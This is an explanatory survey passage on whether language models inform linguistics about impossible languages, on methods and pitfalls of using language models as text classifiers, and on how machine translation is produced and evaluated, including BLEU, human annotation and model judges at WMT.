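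*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same results. The hardest version of English was a random shuffle, which has no structure to learn. The next hardest used a different shuffle for every sentence length, so it was in effect many languages. Several others were almost as easy as English. Bowers and Mitchell consider the successes on impossible languages more telling than the failures, because any learner does badly on something. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version was harder than English, and that a model can be informative about human languages even if it can learn other kinds too.

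Later experiments have not settled the matter. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2024 method to more languages. The models learned each real language about as easily as its altered versions, and often learned an altered version more easily. A comparison within English therefore doesn't reveal a general boundary between possible and impossible languages. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), by contrast, a small GPT-2 had a final loss of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on reversed text. But those training runs lasted fewer than 200 steps, and other researchers have found almost no difference between natural and reversed text.

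Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the comparison with models of up to 14 billion weights. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered version than on a matching version of ordinary English:

| Altered version of English | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker placed four words after the verb | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
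| Second part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Every second word moved to the end | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages because they rely more on meaning and less on grammar. The largest model does almost as well on the marker and the partial reversal as on ordinary English, which supports Chomsky's side on the factual question. But most of the improvement on the marker appears between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, and making Qwen 28 times larger makes little difference. The Qwen models had been trained on 18 trillion tokens before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 10 million words of each altered version, so training data may matter more than size.

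Because of that earlier training, the model already handles English and only has to learn how the new version rearranges it, much as an adult might learn a word game. The result therefore doesn't show that a large model would learn an impossible language from scratch as easily as a real one. The explanation in terms of meaning is also uncertain. Jia and colleagues count an altered version as preserving meaning if the change follows a rule that a model could learn to reverse, so the results may only show that learnable changes are easier for models than random ones.

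There is also little evidence about what people can learn. In a 2003 study, German speakers learned real rules of Italian and Japanese and invented rules based on counting equally accurately, but brain scans showed activity in different areas. Futrell and Mahowald think it is unclear what this means. The study covered few people and few languages, all the participants already spoke a language with largely hierarchical rules, and the different brain activity may reflect a lack of practice with the invented rules. Because nobody can ethically raise a child on an impossible language, *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes using models to generate hypotheses. For example, researchers could limit a model's memory for earlier words and test whether it then separates possible from impossible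 languages more as linguists expect.

### What linguists conclude

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, consider the models useless for linguistics. They describe human language as a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, and a language model as a probabilistic analysis of strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald answer that this contrast is false, because a system can both assign probabilities and represent hierarchy. Children also start from a stream of sound, yet nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. The experiment by Ahuja and colleagues supports this answer. Bolhuis and colleagues also object that children need far less input, and Futrell and Mahowald agree that a form of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument still holds for this reason.

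At the other extreme, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Futrell and Mahowald think this rejects too much. Explaining agreement by listing a network's weights, without mentioning subjects, would be like predicting from the positions of atoms that someone will walk to a coffee shop, without mentioning that the person wants coffee. *Mutually assured disruption* (Ambridge, 2026) makes the more modest claim that the models prove a learner can acquire grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories. This is hard to dispute for English, but it leaves open whether children learn that way.

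Futrell and Mahowald present their view as a middle position. They keep the structures that linguists have described, but think the models support usage-based theories, in which grammar develops from patterns in the language people hear. Ármannsson and colleagues object that such theories are meant to apply to all languages, while most of the evidence is from English. Heinz and Rawski (2026), in *You can't be neutral on a moving train*, call the middle position an illusion. They argue that the supposedly soft preferences of neural networks depend on fixed features of their design and are therefore strict limits. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every learner has limits in this sense, and that the surprise was how much depends on preferences within those limits.

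The models' success also doesn't rule out the theories of Chomsky's school. Another commentator, McCoy, suggests that a network might learn from text the structures that these linguists propose. Futrell and Mahowald say they would count this as a striking victory for the school, but only if researchers found those structures inside a trained model.

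## Using and testing a model as a text classifier

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories. Companies use classifiers to filter spam and sort complaints, and political scientists use them to count how many speeches mention taxes. A language model produces vectors and next-token probabilities, so using one as a classifier means turning these into categories. Four common ways to do this are training a small classifier on the model's vectors, fine-tuning the whole model, comparing the probabilities of the label words, and asking for the label in a prompt.

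### A classifier on frozen vectors

The developer runs each text through the model, saves a vector from inside it, and trains a small classifier on these vectors. The language model's own weights stay frozen. The small classifier is often a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

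P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training only has to find one weight for each number in the vector, plus the constant b, so a few labelled examples can be enough if the vectors already contain the relevant information.

In a well-known early demonstration, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. They did not tell the network which reviews were favourable. A classifier that used all 4,096 numbers in the network's internal state still sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.88% accuracy, and a classifier that used only one of them reached 92.30%. That number became known as the sentiment neuron. When the researchers fixed it at a positive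 or negative value, the network wrote reviews with a matching tone. The network therefore used sentiment in its predictions, presumably because the tone of a review so far helps predict the rest.

On Yelp reviews of businesses, however, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew 10,000-fold. With all the examples it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier based on word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network, trained on product reviews, had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere. A small classifier can't add information that the vectors lack. Frozen vectors are most useful when labelled examples are scarce, or for sorting the same texts in many different ways. Researchers also use such classifiers, called probes, to study what a model represents.

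### Fine-tuning, GPT-1 and BERT

Fine-tuning removes this limit by changing the language model as well. The developer adds an output layer that computes one score per category, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training then adjusts all the weights to reduce −log P(correct category), the same loss as in pretraining but with categories in place of tokens.

This became the standard method in 2018, when researchers began comparing models on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that includes judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. OpenAI's GPT-1, with 117 million weights, scored 72.8 after fine-tuning, compared with 68.9 for the best earlier system. Google's BERT reached 80.5 a few months later. BERT can use later words as well as earlier ones, which helps when the whole text is available from the start. The best BERT was also about three times as large as GPT-1, but a version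 of about the same size beat GPT-1 too. GLUE scores can overstate a skill because a model can get some answers right from word overlap alone.

A fine-tuned classifier can choose only from the categories it was built for, and it gives a probability for each. It is usually small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. But it needs labelled examples, often thousands, and must be retrained whenever the categories change.

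### Comparing label words

The third method needs no training. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to each label word as the next token, such as "positive" and "negative" in Jurafsky and Martin's example. The prompt usually includes a few solved examples.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed how unreliable it can be to classify text by giving a model a few labelled examples in the prompt. They gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights four labelled sentences from film reviews. Changing only their order raised its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model tended to repeat labels that were frequent in the prompt or came near its end. After three positive examples and then one negative, it answered "negative" almost 90% of the time. It also favoured common words as answers. On a test with equal numbers of texts in 14 categories, GPT-3 chose "book"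 11 times as often as "artist".

Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. The program divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here is an invented example:

| | "positive" | "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the review | 0.30 | 0.20 |
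| Probability after an empty input | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| First row divided by second | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With no review, the prompt makes "positive" three times as probable as "negative". Adding the review reduces this ratio to one and a half, so the review itself is evidence for "negative". Correcting for the prompt's bias therefore changes the answer from positive to negative.

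Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but an empty input is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a prompt that asks whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both, the two texts match, which may make the model more likely to answer yes. Statisticians also use "calibration" to mean that, for example, answers with a probability of 0.67 are right 67% of the time. Dividing by the scores for an empty input does not guarantee this.

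### Asking for the label

Most people who classify text with current chatbots describe the categories in a prompt and read the label from the reply. This works without access to the model's probabilities. The prompt can hold a whole codebook, the written rules that human annotators follow, and changing a category only requires editing the prompt.

The model's reply may not be one of the permitted labels. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small DeepSeek model invented labels for 8% of news articles, while several other models did so for less than 1%. A label alone also doesn't show which answers are doubtful.

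### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Brown and colleagues left open whether solved examples teach a model a new task or help it recognise one it learned in pretraining. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls these task learning and task recognition. Researchers separate the two by giving the examples wrong labels.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the examples' correct labels with random choices from the same set. Results usually fell by no more than 5 points, and in classification by 2.6 on average. When the labels were random English words, the standard method's results fell by another 5 to 16 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences also lowered results more than random labels from the original set did in most set-ups. This suggests that the examples mostly helped with task recognition,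 by showing what the texts and labels look like.

But random labels are a weak test of task learning. With two categories, about half of them are still correct, and the rest don't teach a consistent alternative. Exchanging the labels, so that every positive review is labeled "negative" and vice versa, does teach one. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 16 examples per category and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the exchange keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows it perfectly scores close to 0%. The accuracy of small models changed little. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise found that exchanged labels usually made results significantly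 worse.

A model can also follow neither the examples nor the ordinary meaning of the labels consistently. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights was given eight examples with swapped labels, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, which is about chance.

The two influences can be measured separately. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models twelve examples with labels such as "animal" and "food", once in their normal sense and once exchanged. For each prompt they computed a margin:

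margin = ln P(label that fits the examples) − ln P(other label)

The examples and the meaning of the words support the same answer when the labels are normal, but opposite answers when the labels are swapped. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore the influence of the examples, and half the difference is the influence of word meaning.

| Qwen3 base model | Margin, normal labels | Margin, exchanged labels | Influence of examples | Influence of meaning |
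|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The examples and the meaning of the label words both have more influence in larger models, but the influence of the examples grows faster. The smallest model also learns from the examples, but this doesn't show when the labels are swapped because the meaning of the words cancels it out. Post-training made both influences about 2.5 times as large in the 4-billion-weight model and left them nearly balanced. With meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-weight model had a margin of 2.43, more than twice its margin with swapped labels. A neutral name may therefore work better for a category with an unusual definition than a familiar word used in an unfamiliar sense.

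Gao and Gao also traced the mechanism in a Qwen model. About 20 attention heads in the middle layers copy the category of each example sentence into the vector at its label. For a new sentence, about 90 later heads find the labels of example sentences in the same category and copy them. These heads work much like induction heads, but match a category instead of a token. About two dozen other heads make the most recent label less probable, and removing them left the model biased towards that label. They seem to counteract the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that some heads identify the set of labels and others match the text to one of them.

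The set of labels in a prompt can also override the text being classified. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples that were all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. No model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat" more than 12% of the time. Qwen3-8B scored 0%, compared with 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog" and 86% with balanced labels. When the labels were instead a mixture of five nonsense words, the models still gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and put 42% to 67% on the nonsense words. The first result could therefore not be just a reasonable inference from eight identical labels. The models apparently treated the labels in the prompt as the full list of possible answers. Calibration left a gap of 40 points, so a few-shot prompt should contain at least one example of every category.

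### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of texts that get the correct label, and it is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments contain threats. A program that never reports a threat is 95% accurate. A model that flags 50 comments, 30 of them correctly, makes 40 mistakes (20 false alarms and 20 missed threats), so it is 96% accurate and looks hardly any better.

Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are threats, and recall is the share of threats that the model flags. Both are 0.60 here. The F1 score for a category combines them:

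F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model's F1 is 0.60 for threats, where the program that reports nothing gets 0, and 0.98 for harmless comments. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the categories, giving rare categories as much weight as common ones, and is 0.79 here. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions. It equals accuracy when every text gets exactly one label, as here, so it is 0.96. An unspecified "F1" for this model could therefore be 0.60, 0.79 or 0.96.

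### Large models against small fine-tuned ones

In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) fine-tuned three BERT-family models and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were only prompted, with or without examples. The table shows the best macro-F1 of each group and the range of running costs.

| Test | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Cost per million texts, fine-tuned | Cost per million texts, prompted |
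|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| News topics (4) | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| Encyclopedia topics (14) | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

The small models cost far less to run and do clearly worse than the large ones only on full film reviews. However, they trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled texts per test, and the table leaves out the cost of that labelling. At the highest price for the film-review sentences, a large model would label 10,000 texts for about $6, much less than people would charge to label a training set. Fine-tuning is worthwhile when there are many texts to sort or when labelled examples already exist.

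Whether fine-tuning beats prompting also depends on the type of category. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues compared fine-tuned and prompted models in English and several South Slavic languages. Most of the prompted models matched or beat the fine-tuned model at judging sentiment in parliamentary speeches, but fine-tuned models were usually better at identifying topics and genres. People broadly agree on what a negative remark is, whereas the boundary between "government operations" and "law and crime" depends on a particular set of guidelines, which a model can learn from labelled examples. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) also found that a fine-tuned model with 110 million weights beat far larger prompted ones on texts about political conflict.

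A newer model is not necessarily a much better classifier. In the South Slavic comparison, GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.29 and GPT-4o 2.36, with the fine-tuned models third at 3.21. GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds to assign a topic to a speech, while the fine-tuned model took 0.02 seconds.

Large and small models can also be combined. A large model can label the training examples for a small one, or the small model can classify the texts first and pass on only those for which it has low confidence. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned model sent texts to GPT-3.5 when its confidence was below 0.5. The pair reached an F1 of 97.5% on one set of survey answers, at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for every text.

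### Consistency and wrong conclusions

Running the same prompt twice usually gives nearly the same labels, but this is weak evidence that the labels are right. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested three models on German survey answers and found agreement between two runs above 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rewording the prompt can change the labels much more. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tested prompts with the same meaning but different wording, which asked for questions to be sorted by the type of answer they call for. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the wording.

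Even a few errors can mislead if they are unevenly distributed. Suppose two parties each mention the economy in 200 out of 1,000 speeches, and a classifier misses 50 of one party's mentions and makes no other errors. It is 97.5% accurate, yet its results show a statistically significant difference between the parties where none exists.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They used 18 models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, mostly by missing a real effect. The risk was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance. Someone who wanted a particular result could make 94.4% of non-existent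 effects look significant by picking a suitable model and prompt. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, though such a small sample also misses many real effects.

These figures count the human labels as correct, which is sometimes doubtful.

### When people disagree about the label

Annotators often disagree because the text or the codebook is ambiguous. Researchers commonly measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

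alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. When a category is rare, alpha can be low even if people agree on most texts. In one task described in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), pairs of people agreed on 90% of the texts, but alpha was only 0.37. Few texts belonged to the category, so chance alone would have produced disagreement on only about 16% of them.

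The three researchers labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks and gave 13 models the same codebooks. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha was 0.61 between people and 0.47 to 0.64 between models and people, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, it was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between those models and people. The models also had trouble with the same texts as people did. On the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched a third person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed and 66% when those two disagreed.

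A clearer codebook helped both people and models. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues added sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64, although two of the small ones got worse with the longer instructions. The human coders had no training or practice rounds, so a trained team might have agreed more with one another. The study shows that good models agreed with people about as well as these people agreed with each other, but it doesn't show that either group was right.

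Contested labels also limit what a test score can show, as with the disputed pairs in BLiMP. If 10% of the texts are ambiguous and their official labels are effectively coin tosses, even a perfect reader would score only about 95%. Someone who only needs a total can report a range instead of labelling every text one way or the other. If 250 out of 1,000 speeches clearly mention a subject and another 100 are ambiguous, the share is between 25% and 35%. Nakamura and colleagues suggest finding the ambiguous texts by running several models and having people check those the models label differently.

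## How models translate and how translations are judged

The English-to-German transformer of 2017 could only translate. Vaswani and colleagues trained it on about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how much of a translation's wording matches a human translation. Later language models learn to continue text of every kind, without translation as a separate task in pretraining. Yet a base model given "English: field, German: Feld, English: dance, German:" will often continue with "Tanz".

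### Translations in the training text

Models can translate partly because ordinary text contains many translations. A web page may print a poem in two languages, or explain a foreign phrase in brackets. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) call a model's exposure to such text "incidental bilingualism". They searched the training data of Google's large model PaLM and found over 30 million translated sentence pairs in at least 44 languages. The 2017 transformer was trained on less than a sixth as many pairs, but all of them were in the two languages it translated between.

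The three researchers also trained smaller models with and without the bilingual text. Removing it made translation substantially worse, but the effect weakened as model size increased.

In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) added parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) to a small model's training data, which clearly improved its translations. But when all the parallel text came early, the model lost much of the benefit during the rest of its training.

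### From copying words to translating them

Körner and colleagues tracked how the ability to translate developed in a model with 1.7 billion weights, which they trained on 37 billion tokens in nine languages. Half of the text was English, and the rest was divided equally among French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They did not deliberately add parallel text, though a little got in by accident. They saved a copy of the model every 185 million tokens, which gave them 200 stages to compare.

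The test was to translate single words, with five solved examples in each prompt. It used 100 concepts in all 72 combinations of source and target language, or 7,200 items. In 4.4% of the items, the correct answer is the source word itself, such as "ala", which means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. A model that only copies the source word can therefore score a few per cent. The source word and the correct answer share some tokens in another 18.5% of the items and none in the remaining 77.1%.

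| Tokens processed | Behaviour of the model |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | Copies a word from the solved examples in 33.6% of its answers, the highest rate in training |
| 7.5 billion | Begins to copy the source word more often than words from the examples |
| 9.5 billion | Repeats a word correctly 94.1% of the time when asked to, and scores above 90% on MultiBLiMP in six languages |
| About 11 billion | Translates its first words that share no tokens with the answer |
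| 37 billion | Translates 32.1% of all items correctly |

At the peak of the copying phase, copies made up 56.3% of all answers. Copying only part of a word also caused errors. When asked for the French equivalent of the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), the model wrote "irréparable" instead of "erroné". It had copied the first token, "irr", and then completed it as a French word with the wrong meaning.

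The model still copied source words after it learned to translate. At the end of training, about half of its mistakes in translating between Spanish and Portuguese were copies of the source word. Copying is most often correct between these two languages.

Körner and colleagues found that the model had developed most of what it needed to translate before this showed in its answers. They built hybrids that combined the first ten and last eight of the finished model's 24 layers with the middle six from an earlier copy. When that copy was saved at 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the hybrid reached 90% of the finished model's accuracy. Much of the later improvement therefore came from the outer layers, which process the source word and produce a word in the target language.

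Copying the source word depends largely on other weights. Doubling certain attention weights in the first three layers made the finished model copy almost three times as often. Halving them reduced copying and lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points.

The 11-billion-token mark is specific to this model, this mixture of languages and this test. Training also stopped early by current standards. EuroLLM, a model of about the same size trained on 4 trillion tokens, scores 61.1% on the same items. Because some parallel text remained in the data, the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to translate without parallel text.

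### A common stage for all languages

The middle layers may represent meaning in much the same way whatever the language. Designers of early translation systems tried to build such a representation by hand and called it an interlingua. Translating directly between 24 languages in every direction requires 552 routes, but a system with an interlingua needs only 48, one into the interlingua and one out of it for each language.

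In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose that language models develop an interlingua during ordinary training. They tested this in three ways, mainly on the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and Aya 23.

**Predicting the scores.** If every translation passes through a common stage, its quality should depend on how well the model reads the source language and how well it writes the target language. The particular combination should hardly matter. Brinton and colleagues fitted an additive model to the BLEU scores:

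BLEU(source → target) ≈ overall average + source effect + target effect

Suppose the overall average is 25, German as a source adds 2 points and French as a target adds 8. The formula then predicts 35 for German to French. If the real score is 36, the formula leaves one point unexplained, which could be specific to that pair. R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula explains, was 0.932 for Llama and 0.879 for Aya.

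These figures sound like proof that skill in single languages explains translation, but the source and target effects come from the BLEU scores themselves. When the researchers used separate tests in each language as predictors, they explained less:

| Predictor of BLEU | R², Llama | R², Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Source and target averages of the BLEU scores | 0.932 | 0.879 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions in each language | 0.739 | 0.510 |
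| Accuracy on MultiBLiMP | 0.294 | 0.235 |
| Perplexity in each language | 0.046 | 0.002 |

Scores on MultiBLiMP are close to the maximum in many languages, which partly explains the benchmark's weak result. The additive pattern would also appear if the model internally translated everything through English, so the pattern can't show that the common stage is neutral between languages.

The target language affected scores much more than the source language did. Average scores varied 9.3 times as much across target languages as across source languages in Llama, and 3.9 times as much in Aya. Writing a language may be harder for the models than reading it. But part of the difference may come from BLEU, which gives lower scores to languages whose words have many possible endings, because those words are less likely to match exactly.

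**Removing attention heads.** In the second test, Brinton and colleagues looked for heads that make the correct translation more probable when the model is given the matching source sentence than when it is given a different one. They repeated the search for all 56 directions between eight languages, and some heads were among the 20 most influential in every direction. Removing the top ten heads for a target language lowered BLEU about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers. It also harmed answers to the knowledge questions, which involve no translation, more than random removal did. The effect on MultiBLiMP was smaller, so the heads contribute to some tasks in a single language but not all.

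**Training on one language.** The third test used Xhosa, a South African language with little text online. If translation relies on general skill in each language, training on more Xhosa text should improve it even without example translations. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations, and another on unpaired text that was 80% Xhosa.

| BLEU, Xhosa to English | Before | After unpaired text | After parallel text |
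|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya, 3 billion weights | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |

Unpaired text gave 99% of the improvement in Llama and 73% in TinyAya. This is useful to anyone who has plenty of text in a language but few translations. But these figures are for translation into English, which both models already write well, and the additive model suggests that writing the target language is the harder part of translation.

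Both models had also finished pretraining, probably on data that included millions of incidental translations. Brinton and colleagues say that parallel text may be necessary for a common representation to form in the first place. They expect models to use other mechanisms alongside it. They tested no model with more than 8 billion weights.

### What BLEU measures

All three of these tests relied on BLEU, which has been the standard automatic measure for most of the time since 2002. It counts how many of a translation's word sequences also occur in a human translation, called the reference. For example, take "the cat was sitting on the mat" as the translation and "the cat sat on the mat" as the reference:

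| Sequence length | Sequences in the translation | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 5 (the, cat, on, the, mat) | 5/7 |
| 2 words | 6 | 3 (the cat, on the, the mat) | 3/6 |
| 3 words | 5 | 1 (on the mat) | 1/5 |
| 4 words | 4 | 0 | 0/4 |

BLEU combines the four precisions, p₁ to p₄, by multiplying them and taking the fourth root:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

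BP is a penalty for translations that are too short. It equals 1 if the translation is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c that of the translation. Here BP is 1, but p₄ is zero, which makes the product zero, so a perfectly good translation gets a score of zero, the lowest possible.

Suppose another system writes "the dog sat on the mat". Its precisions are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and its score is about 54. BLEU cannot detect that "dog" ruins the meaning and "was sitting" does not.

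In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set before they calculate the precisions, so a single missing sequence no longer makes the score zero. Many chance effects in individual sentences also average out. But a BLEU score of 28.4 doesn't mean that 28.4% of the sentences are right, and it can only be compared with scores on the same test set in the same language.

Other automatic measures are designed to be less strict. chrF compares sequences of characters, so "cats" gets partial credit for "cat". COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict translation quality.

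### How people judge translations

The main public comparison of translation systems takes place every year at the Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT. In recent years its annotators have mostly used error span annotation (ESA):

1. The annotator reads the original and the translation, with the surrounding document for context.
2. They mark every stretch of the translation that contains an error, and label the error minor or major.
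3. They then give the translation a score from 0 to 100.

In the cat example, an annotator would mark "dog" as a major error and leave "was sitting" unmarked. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a more expensive method, specialists also name the type of each error, and a formula converts the errors into a score.

Individual annotators' scores are very noisy. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. The ten scores for one translation had a standard deviation of 15.57 points on average, so it would be normal for one annotator to give 60 and another 80. The team also took pairs of translations of the same text and used scores that translation experts had revised and averaged to determine which was better. Individual annotators picked the better one only 54.7% of the time on average, and the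 best annotator did so 61.29% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A reliable comparison of two good systems therefore needs many texts and several annotators.

WMT planned a contrastive evaluation based on ESA for its 2026 round. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) presents this approach, in which annotators judge several translations at once, so they can apply the same standard to all of them.

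### Language models as judges

Many developers now have a language model do the annotator's job. Tencent's method, TransRubric, gives a model the original, the translation and a list of criteria. The model lists each error with its type and severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100. It can do this with or without a reference translation.

WMT tests such judges by comparing their scores with those of its human annotators. The results below are for eight language pairs from 2026. The first column of figures shows how well a judge agrees with the annotators on the differences between translations of the same passage. The second shows how well it ranks whole systems. The Tencent team calculated the figures for TransRubric, and the others are from WMT.

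| Judge | Single passages | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric with Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| A version of BLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |

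The best models are clearly ahead at judging single passages. BLEU does surprisingly well at judging whole systems, since its errors average out over many texts. In the Tencent team's table, Llama 3.3 scores below chrF at both tasks, which contradicts the team's claim that all the judges based on language models clearly beat conventional measures such as chrF.

A model judge is also much more consistent than a group of people. TransRubric's scores for the same translation varied by only 3.31 points over ten runs. As with text classification, consistent answers can still be wrong. In the test with the ten annotators, TransRubric picked the better translation 59.91% of the time, more often than seven of them.

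Models used as judges may also favour their own translations. In Tencent's main comparison, TransRubric averages the scores of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That model also has the highest average, with 94.09 against 91.84 for Claude Opus 5.5. Under a different method that uses an OpenAI model as the judge, Claude comes first with 83.25 and DeepSeek has 82.68. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek favours itself, but when a ranked model is also a judge, the ranking should be checked with a different judge.

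### WMT25 and the automatic rankings

WMT25 compared 60 translation systems, including general chatbots, commercial translation services and systems that researchers had built for the competition. People judged the results for 15 language pairs. The organisers also entered the human reference translations as if they came from another system, and these reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human references had reached the top group in seven of 11 pairs a year earlier. The language pairs and texts changed between the two years, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of progress.

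A reference translation is one translator's work, often done quickly and for a fixed fee, and its quality varies, so a machine outscoring it doesn't prove that machines now translate better than people. *REBEAL* (2026) lists how earlier references did when specialists marked their errors. In 2024, 18.6% of the passages in the English-to-Spanish reference contained at least one error, and it came eighth out of 15 entries. The Japanese-to-Chinese reference had errors in 31.8% of its passages but still came second, evidently because the texts were harder and the systems also did poorly on them.

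BLEU, chrF and every other reference-based measure are also less reliable when the reference is imperfect. They lower a system's score wherever its translation differs from the reference, even when the system's translation is better.

The organisers of WMT25 published an automatic ranking before the human results were ready, and warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that it might favour systems that use re-ranking. Such a system produces many translations of each sentence and keeps the one that an automatic measure rates highest, or the one most similar to the others. If the measure misses some kind of error, the system will tend to select translations with that error, and a ranking based on a related measure will place the system too high. The human evaluation confirmed that the automatic ranking was misleading.

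### WMT26 and the current standing

In response, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system apart from obvious failures, whereas in 2025 low automatic scores could keep a system out of the human evaluation. The organisers published no automatic ranking in advance. They also encouraged their translators to start from a machine translation and correct it, and used no human reference for many language pairs.

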